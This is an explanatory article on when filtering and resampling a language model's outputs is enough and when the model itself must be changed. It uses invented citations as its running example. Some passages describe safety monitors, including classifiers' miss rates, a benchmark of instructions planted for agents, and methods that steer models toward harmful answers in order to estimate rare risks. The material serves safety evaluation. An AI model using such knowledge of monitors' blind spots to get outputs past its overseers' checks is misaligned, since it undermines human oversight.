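# When filtering a language model's outputs is enough, and when the model itself must be changed

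## What are the ways to stop a model from doing something unwanted?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes more text in reply. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Developers who build chat assistants and coding tools on these models regularly find that a model does something they do not want. For example, it may write insecure code or cite papers that do not exist. Developers can check the model's outputs and hold back the bad ones, or change the model so that it produces fewer of them.

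### A behaviour as a share of the outputs

Because the picks are random, one prompt can lead to many different outputs. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. For a given prompt, a model is therefore a probability distribution over outputs, meaning that each possible output has some probability and the probabilities add up to one. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and define the error rate as the total probability of the errors.

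For any behaviour that a developer wants to suppress, an output is *unwanted* if it shows the behaviour and *acceptable* otherwise. The *base rate*, p, is the share of the model's outputs that are unwanted before anyone tries to suppress the behaviour.

The running example is an assistant that invents citations. A user asks for a published work that supports some claim, and the assistant names one. The output is unwanted if no such work exists, but a real work with the wrong year is acceptable. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large online collections of papers took in about 147,000 invented citations in 2025, assuming the trend up to August held to the end of the year.

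A base rate can change a great deal with the prompts. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields. The share of citations that were made up ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across the models. All ten did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, so the base rate of made-up citations on those prompts was zero.

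The rate of invented citations also varies with subject matter. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on computer science topics and found rates from 14% to 95%. The best model, from DeepSeek, invented 2.6% of its citations in computer vision and 52.5% in "other" computer science. Web search seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by search-equipped models had probably never existed.

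### Where each method acts

Developers can intervene earliest by training the model, before any request arrives. A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into probabilities, and training adjusts them, typically with example answers or with ratings of the model's own answers. The change affects every later request. To make it, a developer needs the weights or a provider willing to run the training for them. Training adds no step when a request arrives, so a user who asks for a citation gets whatever the changed model writes, which may be a real reference or a statement that it has none to offer.

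*Activation steering* changes a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, while it answers a single request. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer picks a concept and finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, for instance by taking the difference between the activations for a prompt about truthfulness and those for a prompt about deception. The developer then adds that direction to the activations at chosen layers as the model writes. The weights don't change, so the developer can switch steering off at once. However, steering requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model over the internet rarely give. Here too, the user gets a changed answer with no sign that it was changed.

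Training and steering are both *internal interventions*. The *reference model* is the model before either of them, or any filter, is applied. An instruction in the prompt ("cite only works you are sure of") changes the input, so it is not an internal intervention. It takes almost no effort to add, but its effect depends heavily on wording. Because a base rate is defined for a set of prompts, adding such an instruction in effect gives the developer a new p to start from.

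Checks during generation examine a model's answer as it is produced, without changing the model. A check acts on a *block*: one token, a run of tokens, a single action by an AI agent, or a whole output. Anthropic runs such checks on its Claude models. Its developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier can stop an answer partway, and the response then ends with a label that marks it as a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any part of the answer that has already arrived. This kind of check needs access to the stream of text. Other checks use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. A probe needs the same access as steering, but it counts as a check because it changes nothing by itself.

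The last method is to check the finished output. A check needs only the text, so a developer can add one to any model, including one that somebody else runs. To catch invented citations, the check might search a bibliographic database.

### What follows a rejection

A *filter* is any check that accepts or rejects an output. What the user gets after a rejection is a separate decision.

The simplest choice is to have a classifier block the request, so that the user sees a refusal. Anthropic distinguishes this from a refusal that the model writes itself, which reaches the developer as ordinary text. Only the model's own refusals are part of its output distribution, as a result of training. A developer can also send the blocked request to a different model. Anthropic does this automatically in its own apps, but customers who use its API have to opt in.

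*Resampling* means drawing new outputs from the same model until the filter accepts one or the attempts reach a limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied it for code, where the model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of automatic tests. The user waits longer and then receives a normal answer. New attempts can only help if the model has some chance of producing an output the filter will accept. Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same Claude model usually leads to another refusal, presumably because the classifier is reacting to the subject of the request.

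A different method is to ask the model to repair its answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works, and let them revise their citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The result of the check goes back into the model's input, so the second attempt comes from a different distribution than the first. This method also relies on the model using the result. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool and then proposed addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds.

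A *scorer* gives each output a number instead of a pass or fail. It is often a reward model, trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. In *best-of-n* sampling, the developer draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method mathematically. In a blockwise version, the developer draws several candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best and continues from there.

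A filter checks each output separately and can reject all of them, whereas best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring candidate, even if all n are invented citations. Adding a threshold turns a scorer into a filter. For example, Xu and colleagues built a checker that scores how closely a cited title matches the nearest title it can find, on a scale up to 1, and accepts the citation if the score exceeds 0.9.

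### Error rates, and a filter to work with

Filters make two kinds of mistake. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of unwanted outputs that the filter accepts. The *false-block rate*, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that it rejects. Together with the base rate they determine the *acceptance rate*, a, the share of all outputs that the filter accepts:

a = pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The first term is the unwanted outputs that slip through, and the second is the acceptable ones that the filter rightly lets pass.

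The example filter has m = 5% and f = 1%. Suppose the assistant produces 1,000 citations and p = 20%. The filter accepts 10 of the 200 invented citations and rejects 190. It accepts 792 of the 800 real ones and rejects 8. It accepts 802 in all, so a = 80.2%.

Real citation checkers reach that miss rate, but the false-block rate is somewhat optimistic. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents a system that detects 97.1% of 957 fabricated citations from rejected conference submissions, a miss rate of 2.9%. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares a range of checkers on one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7, without any lookup, missed 9.4% of the faulty citations and flagged 15.4% of the valid ones. The lowest false-block rate in the main results was 3.7%, with a miss rate of 1%, from a two-stage system built around a tool that the researchers developed alongside the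 benchmark. They treat that result as an upper bound on performance.

Checking titles alone can do better on clean material. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.4% of references in published papers fall at or below their threshold. But when they hand-checked 400 rejected citations written by models, they found that 8 were not invented, a false-block rate of about 2%.

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Kim and colleagues count a real paper cited with the wrong venue as a hallucination, and when they changed how they scored such cases, a different checker ranked first. A developer can measure m and f only after deciding what counts as unwanted.

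Published work uses "false positive" for two opposite errors. In work on verifiers, "positive" usually means that the output passed, so a false positive is a bad output that got through. Stroebl and colleagues use the term this way, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. In work on classifiers, "positive" means that the classifier detected what it was built to detect, so a false positive is a good output that it wrongly flagged. Kim and colleagues call their tools verifiers but follow the classifier convention, so it is safest to check each paper's definition.

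| Term | What it counts | Usual name in work on verifiers | Usual name in work on classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (m) | Unwanted outputs that the filter accepts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| False-block rate (f) | Acceptable outputs that the filter rejects | False negative rate | False positive rate |

Like a base rate, m and f hold only for the kind of material they were measured on. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid citations in the main set and 76% in a set of more recent papers. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or outputs a method handles in use and those it was built and tested on.

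### How far the outputs have moved

Suppressing a behaviour changes the distribution of outputs that users see. That is as true of a filter with resampling as it is of training, even though the filter never touches the model. The standard measure of the size of the change is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write π_ref for the reference model's distribution and π for the new one. Then

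KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words: for each output, take the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed, and average these logarithms over the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

If an assistant invents 20% of its citations and some method reduces that to 5%, the divergence over the two outcomes (invented or real) is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80), or about 0.09 nats. Removing all the invented citations gives ln(1/0.80), or about 0.22 nats. If the assistant had invented 99% of its citations, removing them all would give ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. Swapping π and π_ref changes these values and makes the divergence infinite for complete removal.

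Suppose that the 80% consists of eight real works at 10% each. A perfect filter with resampling raises each of them to 12.5%, and the divergence is still 0.22 nats. A model that has learned to name the same real work every time also invents nothing, but its divergence is ln(1/0.10), about 2.3 nats. Beirami and colleagues explain that small values are preferable because they imply that the reference model's capabilities have largely survived. However, the divergence measures how much the output distribution has changed, not whether the change did harm or whether the outputs that lost probability were worth keeping.

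The developer of the citation-inventing assistant can measure p on a set of prompts and estimate m and f for any available filter. The question is how to use those numbers, the size of the block, and the differences between testing and use to decide whether a filter is enough or the model itself has to change.

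## How common is the behaviour, and how many attempts will resampling take?

A developer measures a base rate by drawing N outputs, counting the unwanted ones and dividing by N. The prompts need to be a random sample of those the system will receive in use, and someone has to label each output. For invented citations, labelling means looking up every reference.

### Counting unwanted outputs

If the true rate is p and the N outputs are independent, the standard error of the estimated rate (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rare behaviour, the error as a fraction of p is more useful. This relative error is roughly 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of unwanted outputs. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 unwanted outputs, which means sampling about 10,000 outputs if p is 1% and about 100,000 if p is 0.1%.

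Often a sample contains no unwanted outputs. If it has N outputs, the developer can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. For example, if an assistant produces 3,000 citations and none is invented, the bound is about 0.1%. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no unwanted outputs when the rate is p, which is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/N, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

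The result is an upper limit and a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such a limit to be cautious can cause errors in later calculations. For the same model, a developer who saw no invented citations in 300 outputs would plan for p = 1%, while one who stopped at 100 would plan for 3%.

Labelling mistakes also matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the developer counts what the example filter rejects. The filter wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable outputs, and these far outnumber the real cases, so the measured rate is about 1.1%.

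If 3,000 outputs come from 30 prompts with 100 outputs each, they are not 3,000 independent tests. They provide a lot of information about the model's behaviour on those 30 prompts and little about its behaviour on any others. A kind of prompt that makes up 1% of traffic would be missing from a random sample of 30 prompts 74% of the time (0.99^30).

### Rates too low to count

Very low rates matter when a model has many users. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million outputs occurs about 2,500 times a day.

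Ordinary tests, which draw one output or a few per prompt, miss such behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on the first test but only 63.9% on the second, so the single-output test did not show the difference between the two models.

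Drawing 10,000 outputs for every prompt is expensive, and for the rarest behaviours it is nowhere near enough. *Importance sampling* gets round the shortage of cases by drawing from a different model, q, that shows the behaviour more often, and then correcting for the difference. Each unwanted output y counts as π_ref(y)/q(y) instead of 1:

p ≈ (1/N) × Σ π_ref(y)/q(y)

where the sum runs over the unwanted outputs among N draws from q. Say the reference model writes a certain fake reference once in 100,000 outputs and q writes it once in 10. Then each appearance counts as 0.0001. In 500 draws from q it appears about 50 times, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0001/500, which is the correct 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would probably have found nothing in 500 draws.

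The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every unwanted output that the reference model can. But if q produces some of them very rarely, those outputs carry very large weights and most runs miss them, so most estimates come out too low.

Angell and colleagues made q by steering the model's activations towards harmful answers. To keep q close to the original model, they blended the two models' probabilities and switched back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for invented facts and flattery, though they tested only 20 leading questions for each. It requires access to the model's internals, and any mistakes by the model that judges the outputs carry over into the estimates.

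For rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained q instead, adjusting its weights to make the event more likely while penalising it for drifting from the original model. They estimated rates as low as one in a billion, where plain sampling would need about 10^11 outputs for a 10% error. They tested the method mainly on whether a given token appears somewhere in the text, because they could calculate the true rate from the model's next-token probabilities without waiting for the token to appear. For rates below 1 in 10 million, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, even counting the training of q. With 128 outputs per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate.

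The gains were much smaller for events involving several tokens. For one three-word sequence that occurred 0.26% of the time, training q made the estimate take about 60 times more compute than plain sampling. So when the behaviour is common enough, a developer should simply count how often it appears in plain samples.

Another approach keeps the original model but changes which outputs it continues. Liu and colleagues generate many outputs at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They copy texts in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting each text's weight so that every group keeps its total probability. The estimate of the event's probability is right on average however they group the texts, but good grouping makes it far less noisy. They got the best results by grouping texts by the model's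 activations early on and by a toxicity score later.

One test estimated how often a model would continue a children's story with toxic text, which happened about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best versions of the method came within 1% to 4% of the reference value when averaged over 40 runs. But the spread between runs was larger than the estimate itself, and the reference value has a standard error of nearly 30% because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

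A third way to reach rare outputs is to edit a finished text step by step and accept or reject each edit, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) do in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their own events, it found none that were rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### When the prompt is the rare part

In all of these tests, the prompt is fixed and the output is sampled at random. A behaviour can also be rare because few prompts trigger it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) isolated this case by using models that always pick the most probable token and prompts made of randomly drawn tokens. They estimated how often tiny models, with one, two or four layers, would produce a particular next token. The true rates, which they found by running about 4.3 billion prompts, lay between one in a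 billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls.

Importance sampling, which here means searching for prompts that favour the target token, gave the most accurate estimates. The main alternative extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary prompts. It splits each record of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, which turns n records into n² artificial ones. This method was less accurate, but it can give an estimate without finding any prompt that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is artificial, because a developer worried about one particular token could easily filter it out.

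*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to the same problem and found that the best method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalised. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering prompt and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros using an adjustment fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the event into stages. If there are nine stages and one case in ten gets through each, the event's rate is one in a billion, but every stage is common enough to measure. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could do better,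 because it tends to overestimate.

For realistic prompts, the most useful work is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues. They give each prompt x its own base rate, p_x, and predict the highest p_x among many more prompts than they have tested. They convert each rate to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p_x). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to make the prediction.

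As a made-up example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a rate above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1 in 10,000. Between those two points, −ln p_x shrinks by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 100,000 would then have a rate above 1.7%, even though the worst rates in the test looked negligible.

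Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

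Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a developer would want to prevent more than that one sentence. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, and the test prompts came from the same distribution as the rest. Each line was fitted to ten data points, so an unlucky test set can also make the forecast inaccurate.

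A developer can expect these methods to find the right order of magnitude at best. For planning retries, that is usually good enough.

### Resampling with a perfect filter

Suppose the filter makes no mistakes, so m = 0 and f = 0. The acceptance rate is then a = 1 − p. Each attempt fails with probability p, so k attempts in a row all fail with probability p^k. The system always makes a first draw, makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of draws is therefore

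1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

This assumes that the model picks its tokens at random. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer on every retry.

The change in the output distribution is just as easy to work out. Resampling removes the unwanted outputs and scales up all the others by the same factor, so an acceptable output y has the new probability

π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − p)

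The KL divergence averages ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is now the same for every remaining output, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = ln(1/(1 − p))

No other way of removing the behaviour completely changes the distribution less. Take any distribution π′ that contains no unwanted outputs. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) = ln(1/(1 − p)) + KL(π′ ‖ π)

and the last term is never negative. In the earlier example with eight real works, this is why always naming the same work costs 2.3 nats and resampling only 0.22. The difference, ln(8), is the price of the lost variety.

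A shift of D nats takes e^D draws on average, so the divergence and the number of draws measure the same thing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the more general result that resampling whole outputs produces exactly the target distribution, in a running time that grows with the largest factor by which any output's probability has to rise. With a perfect filter, that factor is 1/(1 − p).

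| Base rate p | Acceptance rate | Expected draws | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Attempts for a 99% chance of success | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.001 | 10^−30 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 | 10^−10 | 2 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 0.1% | 7 | 0.693 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 | 60% | 90 | 3.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99% | 4,603 | 6.91 |

Below 10% or so, the exact value of p barely affects the cost of resampling. Whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion, nearly every request needs a single draw. (The exact value still matters for how many unwanted outputs a real filter lets through.)

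At the other end of the table, acceptable outputs are rare, and the developer has to measure their rate, 1 − p. The rule of three applies here too. If 3,000 outputs contain nothing acceptable, the acceptance rate is probably below 0.1%, in which case resampling would need at least 1,000 draws on average.

### Why the average misleads

The table assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failing. That holds for repeated attempts at one prompt, but not across prompts.

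Suppose that 99% of prompts have p_x = 0.1% and the other 1% have p_x = 99%. The low-rate prompts need 1.001 draws each on average and the high-rate prompts need 100, so the average request takes 0.99 × 1.001 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2 draws. Half of all draws go to the 1% of prompts with the high rate, and on those prompts ten attempts all fail 90% of the time (0.99^10). Using the average base rate in the formula underestimates both the number of draws and the risk of repeated failure. That average is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99%, or about 1.1%, which gives 1.01 draws per request and a negligible chance of ten straight failures.

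The average number of draws is always at least as high as the average base rate suggests, because 1/(1 − p) rises more steeply as p approaches 1. If even one prompt has p_x = 100%, the expected number of draws is infinite. This can easily happen with citations. When a user asks for a paper proving something that nobody has shown, the only acceptable answer is that there is no such paper, and a model that never gives that answer will fail on every draw.

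Real base rates do vary this much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The same problem arises when the unwanted output is a wrong answer. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Iyengar reports an average solve rate of 27% on a set of maths problems. If every problem had that rate, the success rate within ten tries would be 96%, but calculating it from the rates for the individual problems gives 61%.

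A developer can detect this kind of variation by drawing only two outputs for each of many test prompts. If every prompt had a base rate of 1.1%, the second output would be unwanted 1.1% of the time, whether or not the first was. In the example, the second output is unwanted in 90% of the cases where the first is, because 91% of unwanted first outputs come from the bad prompts. To find out how bad the worst prompts are, the developer has to sample those prompts many more times.

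### Setting a limit, and what to do when it is reached

Because some prompts may never produce an acceptable output, the system needs a limit on attempts. With a limit of k, the expected number of draws for a prompt is (1 − p_x^k)/(1 − p_x), and the chance of ending with nothing acceptable is p_x^k. For the same mixture of prompts:

| Limit on attempts | Average draws per request | Requests with no acceptable output |
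|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.09% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.97% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.90% |
| 100 | 1.62 | 0.37% |
| 500 | 1.98 | 0.007% |

The second attempt is worth making because it succeeds on nearly all the good prompts that failed by chance. After two failures, the prompt is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and each further attempt has a 1% chance of success. Raising the limit from 10 attempts to 100 rescues about half a percent of all requests and takes 100 extra attempts for each one rescued. The extra attempts also make users wait longer, unless the system runs them in parallel.

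When the limit is reached, the system should *abstain*, which means returning no answer and telling the user so. The citation assistant could say that it found no work it could confirm. The system must not return its last attempt, because 0.90% of users in the example would then get an unwanted output, hardly fewer than the 1.09% who would get one with no filter. If the filter is perfect and the system abstains at the limit, no unwanted output reaches a user, and the answers users do get come from the same distribution as they would without a limit.

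Whether an abstention counts as a failure depends on the task. Iyengar counts it as one, which makes sense for maths and code, where a correct solution exists. With a perfect filter, Iyengar's formula for success then reduces to 1 − p^k. For a request that has no true answer, abstaining may be the best response. But abstentions don't affect all users equally. In the example, nearly all of them occur on the same 1% of prompts, so anyone who regularly asks that kind of question will find the assistant useless, even though more than 99% of requests overall are answered.

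Instead of abstaining straight away, the system can send the request to another model, add a search tool, or give the model the reason for the rejection and ask for a correction. Each of these replaces p_x with a new base rate, which the developer has to measure on the prompts that reached the limit, because the average over all prompts is a poor estimate for them. If none of the alternatives has a reasonable acceptance rate on those prompts, a filter can only abstain.

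## How much gets past a filter that makes mistakes?

A perfect filter blocks every unwanted output if the system can abstain. But real filters accept some unwanted outputs, and whenever that happens, the system stops resampling and gives the accepted output to the user.

### The odds after filtering

The acceptance rate a has two parts: pm for unwanted outputs and (1 − p)(1 − f) for acceptable ones. After a rejection, the system draws again from the same model under the same conditions, so the ratio between the two parts is the same on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. Among the outputs that reach users, the odds of an unwanted one (the number of unwanted outputs divided by the number of acceptable ones) are

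odds after filtering = p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − f)

The filter multiplies the original odds by m/(1 − f), regardless of how many attempts the system allows. For the example filter, with m = 5% and f = 1%, this factor is 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20. The expected number of draws is 1/a, by the same argument as for a perfect filter.

| Base rate p | Unwanted share after filtering | Expected draws | Unwanted per million answers |
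|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 1.01 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.02 | 510 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.25 | 12,500 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.9 | 48,000 |
| 95% | 49% | 10.3 | 490,000 |

The filter cuts the share of unwanted outputs by a factor of 20 when they are rare, but only by about half when they make up 95% of what the model writes. It still catches 19 of every 20 unwanted outputs, but the model writes 19 of them for each acceptable one, so about one unwanted output gets through for each acceptable one. At this rate, a perfect filter would need 20 draws on average to pass an output. The example filter needs only 10.3 because about half the time it passes an unwanted output before reaching an acceptable one.

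A developer can also use the formula to work out how good a filter has to be. Suppose at most 1% of answers may be unwanted. With p = 50% and f = 1%, the miss rate has to be 1% or lower. With p = 95%, it has to be about 0.05%, or one miss in 1,900. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would require the filter to catch about 5,700 labelled unwanted outputs without a miss.

Whether the unwanted outputs that get past a filter are tolerable depends on volume. Five invented citations per million may not worry a small company. But if 0.01% of 2.5 billion daily messages were unwanted, the example filter would let through about 12,600 of them a day.

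Many real filters are much weaker than the example. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. On one set of violations, it had m = 15% and f = 9%, which divides the odds by six. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of malicious instructions planted in material that AI agents read, it had m = 46% and f = 10%, which only halves the odds.

### When nearly every rejection is a false block

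In a million outputs with p = 0.01%, the example filter rejects 95 of the 100 unwanted outputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable ones, so about 99% of its rejections are false blocks. If the system refuses whenever the filter rejects, then for every unwanted output it stops, it turns away about 105 users who would have received an acceptable answer.

With resampling, those users wait for one more draw, which nearly always passes, so the system makes only about 1% more draws. A system that resamples can therefore use a much stricter filter than one that refuses.

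In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a model add a sentence to a story and trained a classifier to reject sentences in which a character gets hurt. The final classifier was so strict that it rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences, and it missed 2 of 2,447 injurious ones. Filtering at those rates divides the odds that a sentence is injurious by about 900, although with only two misses the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. When people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A system that refused instead of generating another sentence would have turned away a quarter of the harmless sentences.

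However, a false block requires few extra draws only if the next draw is likely to pass. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random sentences but 50–60% of those proposed during resampling. Presumably some story openings led to far more rejections than others, and those openings accounted for most of the draws.

Resampling can't help when the filter reads the prompt, because the prompt stays the same. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested such a filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. Jev is a model that returns a probability for any judgement a developer specifies. They placed it in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and blocked every prompt that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful. The filter reduced the number of harmful prompts the model answered from 527 of 720 (73.2%) to 17 (2.4%), but increased refusals on 250 safe prompts from 3 to 27 (10.8%).

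Jev itself missed 22 of the harmful prompts (m = 3.1%) and blocked 24 of the safe ones (f = 9.6%). The safe prompts come from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "What is suicide?", so f would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. The miss rate was 0.6% on one set of harmful prompts and 9.5% on the other.

Raising the threshold to 0.765 cut refusals of safe prompts to 4.0% but raised the share of harmful prompts answered to 4.6%. A system that only blocks has to accept more of one error to reduce the other. Tuning the threshold on a small sample is also unreliable. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari set a threshold to keep refusals under 10% on part of their data, refusals on the rest came to 14%.

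They also tried letting the model answer borderline prompts and having Jev check the answers. This second check blocked 13 answers, 6 of them to safe prompts. In principle, resampling could have produced answers to those six prompts that passed the check, but the study blocked answers without resampling. Its model also always picked the most probable token, so a retry would have produced the same text.

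For a filter that blocks, then, the false-positive rate f matters beyond its effect on m/(1 − f). *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers that each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions. Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. If their miss rates m are similar, m/(1 − f) is nearly the same for both, but Llama-Guard blocked about five times as many harmless questions.

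### Choosing the threshold

If a filter applies a threshold to a score, a stricter threshold lowers m and raises f. The table shows four settings of a made-up filter, including the example filter, for an assistant that invents 20% of its citations.

| Threshold | m | f | Unwanted share after filtering | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 1.19 |
| Example filter | 5% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.25 |
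| Strict | 1% | 20% | 0.31% | 1.56 |
| Very strict | 0.2% | 80% | 0.25% | 6.23 |

If the system refuses after a rejection, moving from the example filter to the strict setting loses a fifth of its good answers. If it resamples, the same move adds about a third of a draw per request and removes three quarters of the remaining invented citations. The very strict setting is a poor choice because it uses 4.7 more draws per request than the strict one to lower the rate of invented citations from 0.31% to 0.25%. That is worthwhile only if an invented citation does at least as much damage as the cost of about 7,500 draws.

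*Youden's index*, 1 − f − m, is a common single measure of a filter's quality. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows how it affects resampling, which in this notation lowers the unwanted share by p(1 − p)(1 − f − m)/a. If the index is zero, the filter accepts wanted and unwanted outputs equally often, so the unwanted share doesn't fall. The index gives the two errors equal weight, although they aren't equally bad for resampling. Swapping the example filter's error rates, so that m = 1% and f = 5%, leaves the index at 0.94. But at p = 50%, the swap reduces the unwanted share after resampling from 4.8% to 1.0%, while the average number of draws rises from 1.9 to 2.1.

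*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out how much a stricter threshold can help. It plots 1 − f against m for every possible threshold, which gives the filter's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). A line from the origin to a point on the curve has slope (1 − f)/m, the number by which the filter divides the odds. On a typical curve, this line gets steeper as the threshold gets stricter, up to the slope of the curve at the origin. That slope is the most by which resampling with the filter can divide the odds. For the filter in the table, if the curve runs straight from the very strict setting to the origin, the slope is 100 all the way, so any stricter threshold uses more draws and still leaves 0.25% unwanted.

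The ceiling disappears if some acceptable outputs score higher than every unwanted one. The developer can then remove the behaviour completely by drawing outputs until one of those appears, which takes a finite number of draws. This is possible for citations if an exact match in a reliable database gets the top score.

Training a model against the same filter may not avoid this limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the training penalizes KL divergence from the reference model, then as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible result approaches the distribution that resampling produces.

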